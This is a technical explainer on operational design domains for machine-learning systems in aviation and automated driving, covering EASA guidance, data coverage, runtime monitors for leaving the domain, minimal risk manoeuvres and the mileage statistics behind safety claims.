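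|---|---|---|
| Runway 30 to 45 m wide, 400 m to 4 km away | Runway 15 to 225 pixels wide in the image | Runways of every width in that range |
| Descent angle 2.5° to 3.5° | Same angles, with height tied to distance | High and low approaches at each distance |
| Between sunrise and sunset | Sun 0° to 60° above the horizon, in any direction | Sun ahead, behind and to the side, at each height |
| Paved runway, dry or wet | Same | Both surfaces in every light |
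| Camera working | Blur of at most 2 pixels | Sharp and slightly blurred images |

The pixel widths in the first row follow from the OD. A runway of width W at distance d appears

f × W / d

pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. If f is 2,000, a 30 m runway at 4 km is 15 pixels wide, and a 45 m runway at 400 m is 225 pixels wide.

In the second row, the range of one parameter depends on another, and EASA expects the OD to record such dependencies. On these descents, the aircraft is 175 to 245 m above the runway at 4 km, but only 17 to 24 m above it at 400 m. If the developer listed the height and distance ranges separately, the domain would include an aircraft 245 m up and 400 m away, which would have to descend at more than 30° to reach the runway.

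EASA leaves the method of tracing to the developer. Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), propose a framework of five steps, each of which provides material for the next. The team writes the concept of operations, sets out the OD in a table, and breaks down the system to find the functions that machine learning will perform. It then derives the ODD, with a range and a distribution for each parameter, and uses the ODD to help choose the model's inputs. With tables like these, an engineer could trace the 15-pixel limit back to the 4 km distance it came from. If an airline later wanted guidance from 6 km, the developer could see that the network would need images of runways only 10 pixels wide.

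Werner and colleagues tried the framework on PYCASX, a research system for avoiding mid-air collisions. PYCASX is related to ACAS X, which takes its advice to pilots from precalculated tables. These tables are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers, so PYCASX compresses them with neural networks. The framework produced a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same application, but this is a limited test because a more detailed ODD may still be wrong. The framework also meets only some of the objectives that a complete assurance case would need.

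### Do the data cover the ODD?

The next task is to show that the dataset matches the ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes EASA's anticipated means of compliance for objective DM-08, which calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness.

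Data are complete if they include every part of the ODD, and representative if they match the conditions the system will meet, including how often it will meet them. These aims can conflict. If a certain kind of glare occurs in one approach in a thousand, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten examples, too few to judge how the network handles glare. Adding 500 more glare images makes the set more complete but less representative. The developer should then report results for glare separately, or weight them by how often glare occurs.

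To check completeness, a developer can divide each parameter's range into bins and look for combinations of bins with no data. Suppose the runway developer uses seven bins for the runway's width in pixels, two for descent angle, six for the sun's height, six for its direction and two for the surface. Without blur, there are 7 × 2 × 6 × 6 × 2 = 1,008 combinations.

The dataset contains many images of wet runways and many with a low sun ahead, but none with both, a combination in which glare off the water can hide the runway's edges. Checking one parameter at a time reveals no gaps, because every bin of every parameter contains images, but checking combinations reveals 14 empty ones, one for each pairing of width and descent angle.

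These 14 are only 1.4% of the combinations, but they can make the claim false. Suppose the developer claims that the network misses the runway in at most 1 image per 1,000, and tests on the other 994 combinations find 0.5 misses per 1,000. In the untested glare, the network actually misses 100 per 1,000. At an airfield on a rainy west coast, this glare might affect 5% of images, and the overall rate would be

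0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.5 misses per 1,000.

The network is inside its ODD the whole time, but its rate is more than five times the promised rate, and the test results do not show this.

The developer can collect the missing images or exclude wet runways with a low sun ahead from the network's ODD. If it excludes them, the airline still expects to land in those conditions, so the rest of the system has to deal with them, for instance by blanking the display. If the rest of the system can't, the developer must also shrink the OD and tell pilots about the new limit.

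Gaps in real datasets can be far larger. Stefani and colleagues, also at the DLR, developed a method for checking coverage and applied it to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. VerticalCAS has five variables: the height difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these variables into bins gives 55,296,000 combinations.

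The team first reduced the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed to one bin each, which left 192,000 combinations. It then used physics to remove combinations that couldn't lead to a near-collision, defined as a vertical gap of 100 feet or less. An aircraft that climbs or descends at up to 3,200 feet a minute can close at most 533 feet in ten seconds, so a gap of more than 633 feet with ten seconds left can't become a near-collision. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

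The team's earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, which covered 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.62%. A large dataset can therefore still leave most combinations uncovered. The team hadn't designed the simulations for coverage, so the low figure isn't evidence against VerticalCAS. The method also lists the missing combinations, which the team can then simulate.

Choosing the bins takes a lot of judgement. The team could fix the other aircraft's vertical speed because that aircraft always flew level in its simulations. Real aircraft also climb and descend, and even complete coverage of the 76,416 combinations would provide no evidence about encounters with climbing or descending aircraft. Coverage is also a weak test of behaviour, because a combination counts as covered once it contains one data point, whether or not the system gave good advice there. Stefani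 and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Rare values, errors and missing parameters

A check of bins can find missing combinations of the listed parameters, but not a parameter that nobody listed or an image with the wrong label. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, address these problems by defining the ODD through the data that a model may receive. They specify each parameter's range and, where relevant, how often its values occur. The parameters describe the environment, the aircraft's operation and the health of the system, so the ODD can state whether the model must handle a failed sensor.

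They then sort data into categories. The examples in this table come from the invented runway system.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the ODD | Dry runway 2 km away, sun high |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | The same runway with the sun on the horizon |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Sun on the horizon, descent at 3.5°, runway 15 pixels wide |
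| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Approach at night |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD because of a data error | Distance of 3,000 feet recorded as 3,000 metres |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because its description lacks a parameter | Closed runway with large crosses painted on it |

An inlier is hard to detect because its values look normal. A novelty, like the wet motorway in the car example, counts as inside the ODD because the ODD lacks a parameter that would exclude it. Someone has to identify that parameter before it can be added.

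The categories also determine whether the model or the surrounding constituent must handle each kind of data. Kaakai and colleagues require the model to generalise from nominal training data to unseen nominal data, and to behave correctly on edge cases and on any corner cases that belong to its intended function. The surrounding constituent must handle inputs outside the model's ODD, for example through processing that detects anomalies.

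One example shows how a lack of data can shrink a model's domain. A machine-learning function supports take-offs at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Take-offs below sea level provide too little training data, so the designers restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level. The constituent's ODD still extends down to −1,300 feet. A take-off below sea level is therefore an outlier for the model but a valid case for the constituent, which needs some other way of handling it. Describing the two domains separately keeps the shortage of data visible.

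Kaakai and colleagues also describe a case where the specified ODD may be too small. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 at take-off. If the designers meant to include them, a requirement is missing, and the company discovers this only when such aircraft enter service.

### Training, implementation and monitoring

Once the data are ready, the developer trains the model and measures its performance on test images held out of training. Objective LM-04 in the EASA paper concerns generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the model may perform on new data from its domain. Such bounds usually depend on the amount of data and hold only if new data follow the same distribution as the old. EASA says the anticipated means of meeting this objective are still immature for unsupervised learning. Stefani and colleagues also cite LM-16 among the objectives that require verification across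 the whole ODD.

The trained model usually runs on a powerful computer on the ground. To fit it onto aircraft hardware, engineers may compress it or store its weights with fewer digits, and either change can alter its output. Because a runway only 15 pixels wide leaves little room for error, the developer has to verify the model again after implementation, against the same ODD. EASA calls the whole sequence W-shaped because it adds a second V to the V-shaped diagram that engineers use for conventional development.

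EASA then expects the system to record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. The ODD is the reference for monitoring the model's inputs. The model stays frozen, but its surroundings can change. If airports adopted a new style of runway marking, every parameter in the runway system's table could stay in range while the images became steadily less like the training data. A range check would miss this, so the system would also need a way to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

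EASA accepts that developers may not be able to meet every objective for a model they can't fully explain, and a separate part of its framework covers how to mitigate the remaining risk. For the runway system, a developer might compare the network's result with satellite navigation and blank the display when the two disagree. This protects the pilot from some errors that testing missed, though not when both sources are wrong.

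### Calculating the domain from recorded data

For some systems, experts can't write a complete ODD in advance. For example, an aircraft's safe landing speed depends on weather and visibility, and such relationships can be very hard to specify. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual order by collecting data first and calculating the ODD from it.

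Their software treats each recorded condition as an anchor point. Any other condition x has an affinity to anchor i, written αᵢ(x). The affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance, along a bell-shaped curve called a kernel. The software combines the affinities to all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition with affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two anchors, and zero to the rest, scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using data not used in the construction, so that it excludes at most a chosen share of genuine conditions, such as 10%. If the developer also has examples of conditions outside the ODD, the software narrows the nearby curves until those examples score close to zero.

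Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of a collision-avoidance system. They already knew each part's ODD, so they could compare it with the calculated one. They drew half of the test conditions from the full parameter ranges plus a small margin, and the other half from near the anchors.

| | Vertical part | Horizontal part |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions used as anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
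| Share of test conditions inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Share of accepted conditions inside the known ODD | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Share of conditions inside the known ODD that the method accepts | 59.2% | 46.1% |

Nearly everything the method accepts belongs in the ODD, but it rejects about 41% of valid conditions in the vertical part and 54% in the horizontal part. The recorded data does not cover large parts of the known ODD, and the method can't infer that those parts belong to it. For a safety claim, wrongly excluding a condition is usually better than wrongly including one. But an aircraft that used this boundary for monitoring might often warn its pilots during encounters the system could handle.

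A simpler method draws a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. This can include large regions with no data. In another experiment, the team excluded one region from the vertical data. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of held-out conditions from that region, compared with 4.2% for the kernel method. After the team supplied examples from the region as conditions to exclude, the figure fell to 0.55%.

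The method did worse on an artificial domain with five dimensions and few data points. With the default kernel width and a fixed threshold, the calculated region barely overlapped the true one. All the validation data came from the same sources as the anchors. Christensen and colleagues haven't tested how the method performs when the data distribution shifts between development and operation, or when examples are wrongly labelled.

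### Is such a claim circular?

Calculating the ODD from the data makes the evidence for completeness circular. Under DM-08, the test data should cover the ODD. If the ODD is the region around the collected data, those data cover it almost automatically. The runway developer could then report full coverage without any images of a wet runway in low sun, because that combination would lie outside the calculated ODD. Holding back some images for testing wouldn't help much, since they would come from the same collection and have the same gap.

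The kernel method uses the location of the data, not whether the network gave correct answers, so a separate test can still find that the network fails inside the calculated ODD. The evidence about risk therefore need not be circular. Dangerous conditions that appear in the data stay inside the boundary, which Christensen and colleagues say reflects "where operational data are dense", not which conditions are safe. They treat the calculated ODD as one piece of evidence for a safety case and want it to supplement expert knowledge.

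A developer could make the evidence about risk circular by redrawing the ODD's boundary after seeing the test results. Suppose the network fails in 30 of the 1,008 combinations and the developer removes all 30 from the ODD. The same test images must then show no failures. The network may have passed some of the remaining combinations only by luck, so the developer needs new images to support the claim about the smaller ODD.

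Tracing to the OD under DA-03 can avoid circularity in judging completeness, because the OD comes from the flights that people intend to make. For example, an airline may plan to land on wet runways at sunset even if the developer has no images of those conditions. Comparing the calculated ODD with the OD shows the developer which conditions need more data or another safeguard. Kaakai and colleagues treat take-offs below sea level in much the same way. A calculated ODD is therefore a useful check on a written one, but the developer needs an independently written OD to tell which conditions are missing.

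### Where the rules stand

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It is also meant to support AI in the aviation domains identified in the act's Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation.

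The proposal covers data-driven AI that assists people or cooperates with them (Levels 1 and 2). Issue 2 of the Concept Paper had left large language models out of its scope but included them in EASA's longer-term plans. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA wants to allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. By 10 September, EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. Two industry bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, are preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that uses a similar concept of the ODD. Werner and colleagues expected its first publication in 2026.

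In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also explores Level 3 systems, which may operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present. With nobody present, a Level 3 system would have to detect for itself that it had left its ODD, whereas a pilot using the Level 1 runway system may notice that its guidance is wrong by looking out of the window.

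## Can a system tell when it has left its domain?

A vehicle with nobody on board has to detect an ODD exit from its own measurements. A component called a monitor does this while the system runs. It can compare the measurements with the written boundary, such as a limit of 2.5 mm of rain an hour, or with a statistical boundary around the model's training data. These two boundaries rarely coincide, and EASA asks for both comparisons in its guidance.

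The table applies them to the feature that drives on motorways in dry daylight. Suppose its training data happen to include some drives in drizzle.

| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the written ODD** | Dry motorway at noon. The claim applies, and the tests support it. | Lorry carrying traffic lights. The claim applies, but the tests give little evidence about this case. |
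| **Outside the written ODD** | Drizzle. The claim does not apply, although the car may drive well. | Snowstorm. The claim does not apply, and the car may drive badly. |

A monitor that checks only the written limits won't raise an alarm when the lorry passes. A statistical monitor won't detect the drizzle, so the car will keep driving even though no safety claim covers it.

Such mismatches occur in real datasets. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The team found that only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside the ODD. They removed the other 36% because a network trained on the full set would have treated those images as ordinary.

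Neither boundary shows where the model gives correct answers. A network can succeed on an unfamiliar image and fail on a familiar one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) warns that very good scores at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and proposes judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes looking inside the network for the features it needs to locate the runway, because an image can look normal and produce a confident answer without activating those features.

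### Measuring the conditions directly

The simplest monitor has a sensor or a map for each attribute of the ODD. It converts each reading into the ODD's units, compares it with the permitted range and raises an alarm if any value is outside its range.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built at the German Aerospace Center for an air taxi that must not land on people. A camera and a neural network search the landing pad for people. The flight tests used a drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. The network's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s, camera angles within 10° of vertical and an area marked on a map.

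Satellite positioning gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the monitor subtracted the terrain height, taken from a map, to get height above the ground. If any value left its range, a software switch marked the network's results as untrustworthy. The monitor did not yet control the autopilot.

The team made twelve flights, some deliberately outside the ODD, and labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. The results are for the network that detects people.

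| | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mannequins that the network found | 51% | 87% |
| Share of its detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |

The written boundary separated good performance from poor performance. But the network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside its ODD, and a monitor of height and speed can't catch those misses. The monitor's own detection and false-alarm rates depend on the accuracy of its sensors and terrain map.

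A system can directly check only the ODD attributes that its onboard equipment can measure. The ODD in the runway study requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the dataset records no weather, so the monitor checks only the aircraft's position and orientation. Dario and colleagues made 33,180 degraded copies of their test images by adding fog, blur, brightness or noise. The monitor can't detect any of these changes because the recorded position stays the same.

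Where a direct check is possible, a developer can estimate how much out-of-scope use it will detect. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives the example of a component intended only for Germany. If half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad, and a position check catches 99% of that half, the check detects 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. Detecting the other half, which happens within Germany, requires a different kind of monitor.

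### Scoring how unusual an input is

A statistical monitor reduces each training image to one or more numbers and records how often each value occurs. The developer picks a cut-off beyond which the training data contain too few examples to trust the network. In use, the monitor calculates the same numbers for each new image and flags any image beyond the cut-off.

Torens and colleagues used four image properties: brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edges. For their last flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a fault. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s, well within its written limits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the blurred images scored at most 0.01 for edges, while the unblurred images in the comparison scored at least 0.1. Any cut-off between these values would have flagged every blurred image and none of the unblurred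 ones.

This perfect result came from an easy test, because the team compared the values after the flight and three layers of tape is a severe fault. The other three properties hardly changed, so a monitor without the edge measurement would probably have missed the blur.

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, examined this problem for a camera system that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes three kinds of check that could work together. The first covers operating parameters such as altitude and time of day, and the second covers image quality, including brightness and contrast. The third, a more complex "distribution discriminator", looks for deviations that the first two miss.

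Cima and colleagues explain why no such monitor can give a definite yes or no. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, too many for most statistical methods, so the monitor has to compress it. If the compressed values don't follow the expected distribution, neither do the images. But unfamiliar images can still produce normal compressed values, as when a strange aircraft appears in a picture of ordinary brightness and contrast. They therefore treat each test as evidence, and call for careful analysis of how likely unfamiliar data are to get past the monitor.

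They also show that a warning makes a failure less severe. They class the failure as minor if the system stops detecting traffic but warns the pilots. If it gives no warning and another aircraft poses a threat, they class the failure as hazardous, or as catastrophic on an autonomous aircraft.

A more sensitive monitor also raises more false alarms. Researchers often set the cut-off so that a detector catches 95% of abnormal inputs, then report the share of normal inputs it flags. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that a detector with no useful information scores about 0.95 on this measure. Even a detector that scores 0.05 would produce 45 false flags a minute on a camera that takes 15 images a second.

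The monitor can wait for several flags in a row to reduce false alarms, but it then reacts more slowly. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore measures both the worst-case average delay and the mean time between false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) uses the same two measures and notes that stricter control of false alarms often lengthens the delay. Waiting also removes fewer false alarms than one might expect, because consecutive images look alike, so an image that wrongly triggers a flag is likely to be followed by another that does the same.

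### What a detector can learn from normal data

A developer can measure a detector's false alarm rate with normal images held back from training. The detection rate is much harder to establish, because nobody has a representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs the system might encounter. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* concludes that developers can compare advanced detectors on particular datasets but can't obtain an absolute detection rate.

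Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove a related limit, that in general no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Learning here means that the method's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of familiar examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. One reason is that the familiar and unfamiliar sources can overlap, so the same image may come from either.

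Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that removing the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in the spaces between the examples. They also show which further assumptions help. A regulator also needs to know how much data is enough.

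| Assumption, besides no overlap | Can a method learn to detect unfamiliar inputs? | Can one number of examples suffice for every case? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The probability density of familiar or unfamiliar inputs varies smoothly, within a known limit | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
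| The familiar region has no dents or holes | No, with two or more dimensions | No |
| The familiar region has no dents or holes, and its inputs have a probability density | Yes | No |

Visibility gives a simple example of the gap. Suppose familiar images have visibilities from 200 to 1,000 m, and every unfamiliar image differs in visibility from all of them by more than 20 m. The detector can then safely accept anything within 20 m of a training example. Forty examples, one in each 20 m interval, cover the whole range.

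Real fog leaves no such gap, because visibility falls smoothly from 201 m to 199 m. Many ODD exits are similarly gradual, so they violate the assumption that would make detection easiest. Fang and colleagues find better prospects for detecting images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic and suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties such as gaps.

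A developer who relies on a statistical monitor should therefore state which assumption the monitor needs and argue that it holds in the ODD. The theorems don't apply to a rain gauge with a written limit, because nobody has to learn that boundary from examples. Learned monitors also create a regress. Christensen and colleagues excluded neural detectors from their comparison because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

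### Recognising conditions with vision-language models

Some written conditions, such as worn lane markings or sleet, have no simple sensor. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, is another way to check them. The developer describes each condition in words instead of training a separate detector for it.

In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested this "zero-shot" approach, giving the models no training for the task. They collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 conditions. Their best method sent each image to the model five times, with separate instructions for scenery, signs, weather, road markings and conditions that can trigger errors. Each set listed the possible labels and required brief reasoning before an answer. A monitor could then compare the returned labels with the ODD.

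With this method, GPT-4o recognised 73% of the conditions, up from 40% with a plain list of labels. Asking the model to re-examine its answers lowered the share to 36%. In a comparison of four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 73%, but it recognised only 69% of the weather conditions.

Each image had one label even if it showed several conditions, so this test could not count false alarms. The team ran a second test on Mapillary Vistas, a set of street scenes with fewer and more common categories. GPT-4o found 92% of the labelled elements, and 18% of its detections were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98%, and 29% of its detections were wrong. Ünal and colleagues point out that a false detection can trigger an unnecessary stop, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

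They consider 73% too low for a model to serve as the only ODD sensor on board, and suggest using it to check routes beforehand, when people can correct its mistakes. Newer models would probably score higher. Speed is also an obstacle, because the best method used about 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of instructions per image.

### From detection to a safe state

Once the system detects that it has left its domain, a Level 3 system hands control to the driver, while a Level 4 system performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. This manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which a crash is as unlikely as circumstances allow. A hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop than a live lane. Cima and colleagues note that stopping may not be the safest option on a highway or a runway, and an aeroplane in flight can't stop at all.

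The system can also respond in stages, such as by slowing down before it reaches the boundary. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews research on such responses, including a finding that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect safety. It concludes that engineers shouldn't model a vehicle that has had a fault as simply working or not working.

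*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out part of a safety case for how automated trucks driving between two hubs handle leaving their operational design domain. The developer argues that the truck classifies each condition correctly and recognises when the conditions put it outside the domain. A further claim would connect that recognition to the manoeuvre the truck then performs. Once the trucks are in service, the operator could check that the argument still holds by tracking how often they fail to detect snowfall.

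An undetected exit can also leave a vehicle without a fallback. In an example from *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a vehicle outside its ODD can still drive but can't perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. If something then fails, it will stop safely only by chance. According to the same paper, a vehicle near the boundary may move in and out of its ODD many times without detecting it. A monitor that detects these crossings needs a margin to avoid constantly switching automated driving on and off. For example, it might end automated driving at 2.5 mm of rain an hour and allow it again only below 2 mm.

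### How far a car travels after entering fog

Suppose a car's ODD requires 200 m of visibility, and the car drives into fog where visibility is 50 m. Its monitor reacts only after flagging 30 consecutive images, which takes 2 seconds at 15 images a second. A Level 3 car then gives its driver 10 seconds to respond. If the driver doesn't, the car brakes at 4 m/s², normally the limit for a minimal risk manoeuvre under the EU regulation. A Level 4 car brakes as soon as the monitor reacts.

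At speed v, braking takes v² / (2 × 4) metres. The car covers these distances:

| Stage | At 60 km/h | At 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reacts, 2 s | 33 m | 67 m |
| Driver fails to respond, 10 s | 167 m | 333 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 35 m | 139 m |
| **Total, Level 4** | **68 m** | **206 m** |
| **Total, Level 3** | **235 m** | **539 m** |

Suppose a broken-down car stands in the lane and comes into view 50 m ahead. With the EU regulation's figures for emergency braking, a car at 60 km/h needs 27 m to stop. At 120 km/h it needs 101 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 89 km/h. These figures optimistically assume that the car recognises the obstacle as soon as it is visible. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), camera-based detectors miss more objects in bad weather, and real test sets are small (Foggy Driving has only 101 images).

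The Level 3 car could slow to 60 km/h during the handover. It can stop within 50 m only from about 83 km/h or less. If it brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as the monitor reacts, it covers about 140 m at speeds too high for the visibility. If it holds 120 km/h until the ten seconds run out, that distance rises to about 470 m.

Delay also limits d, the share of time outside the ODD in which the system has detected its exit. If each exit lasts 20 seconds, a monitor that detects every exit but takes 2 seconds to do so has a d of 0.9. In the earlier calculation, which used invented risks, undetected exits caused nearly half of all injuries when d was 0.9.

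### What counts as operating outside the ODD

The group drafting guidance for the new UN rules has had to define operation outside the ODD. A proposal that UNECE published replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" and refers to "an ADS feature" instead of "the ADS". The changes are a compromise among the stakeholders.

"Violation" suggests that someone broke a rule, but a sudden fog bank can put a car outside its ODD through no one's fault. The new wording concerns the conditions themselves, which is closer to a definition of ODD exit that doesn't depend on detection. The reference to a feature also matters because each feature has its own ODD.

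A UNECE status paper lists examples and metrics for operation outside the ODD as unfinished parts of the guidance on in-service reporting. The guidance was on the agenda again when the group met in Sydney in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The choice of metric could change the reported figures considerably. For the Level 3 car in the fog at 120 km/h, a manufacturer would report 2 seconds outside the domain if the metric covers only the time before the monitor reacts, or about 20 seconds if it also includes the fallback, which lasts until the car stops. Manufacturers also can't count exits their vehicles never detected unless they compare driving logs with an independent source, such as weather-station records.

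## How much evidence does a claim about a domain need?

A vehicle that detects every ODD exit still has to drive safely inside its ODD. The certification claim is that the risk there is at most r. The most direct evidence for that limit is a long record of driving without an injury, and a smaller r requires a longer record.

### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability p of injuring someone on every mile, and that the miles are independent of one another. The probability that it drives n miles without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would take a lot of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that luck would have only a 5% chance:

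(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After three million miles without an injury, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the injury rate is at most one per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving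 alone cannot demonstrate safety before sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

By the same rule, a fleet would have to run for 30 million hours without a death to support the European Commission's target of one death per ten million hours. A capped fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would take almost seven years to reach that total.

Developers have since turned to evidence that accumulates faster. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so it would take just under 4 million miles without an injury to show that a system matches the national rate of reported injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, cites insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. In another study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation.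 Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver.

The 275 million miles applies to a car that can drive anywhere a person can, which is why Kalra and Paddock used the national average. For a limited ODD, the comparison should be with people driving in the same conditions. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles in the parts of Phoenix it serves, and 0.39 in San Francisco. Because the human rate is lower in Phoenix, a fleet would need 30 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it matches that rate, compared with fewer than 8 million in San Francisco.

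The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes while the miles add up, as Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers. Developers update driving software often, and under a strict reading, the count would restart with every release. Waymo pools its releases because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole programme, but it gives weaker evidence about the software now on the road.

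### Miles count only for the conditions they sample

Suppose an ODD includes rain, and that cars in service will drive 90% of their miles in the dry and 10% in rain. The developer tests only on dry days and records three million miles without an injury. This limits the dry rate to one per million miles, but the rain rate could still be anything. If it is ten times the dry limit, the overall rate could be

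0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 injuries per million miles,

nearly double what the test record seems to promise.

Three million event-free miles in the real mix of weather would put an upper bound of one event per million miles on the overall rate. Only 300,000 of those miles would be rainy, so the upper bound for rain alone would be ten per million, and the one-per-million claim would hold only as an average over the ODD.

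A test record can also support a claim about a different mix of conditions. Write a(c) for the share of test miles driven in condition c, b(c) for its share in the new place and h(c) for the injury rate in that condition. The new rate is the sum of b(c) × h(c) over all conditions. Multiplying and dividing each term by a(c) gives

new rate = sum of [b(c) / a(c)] × a(c) × h(c) ≤ M × old rate,

where M is the largest value of b(c) / a(c). Statisticians call this fraction a density ratio. If the cars move from a city with 10% rain to one with 30%, the ratio is 3 for rain and 0.78 for dry weather, so M is 3. A limit of one injury per million miles in the first city becomes three per million in the second. The new rate would be that high only if every injury happened in rain.

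If the tests included no rain, a(c) is zero for rain and the ratio is infinite. The bound then gives no limit, however many dry miles the cars have driven.

The bound also requires h(c) to be the same in both places. "Rain" may mean drizzle in one city and cloudbursts in the other, and "dry" may include very different amounts of low sun. A developer can divide the conditions more finely, but each one then has fewer miles.

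An ODD with ten attributes, each with four possible values, has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Showing that the injury rate is at most one per million miles in every combination would take three million miles without an injury in each, or about 3.1 trillion in total. Drivers in the United States covered 3.3 trillion miles in 2024, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*.

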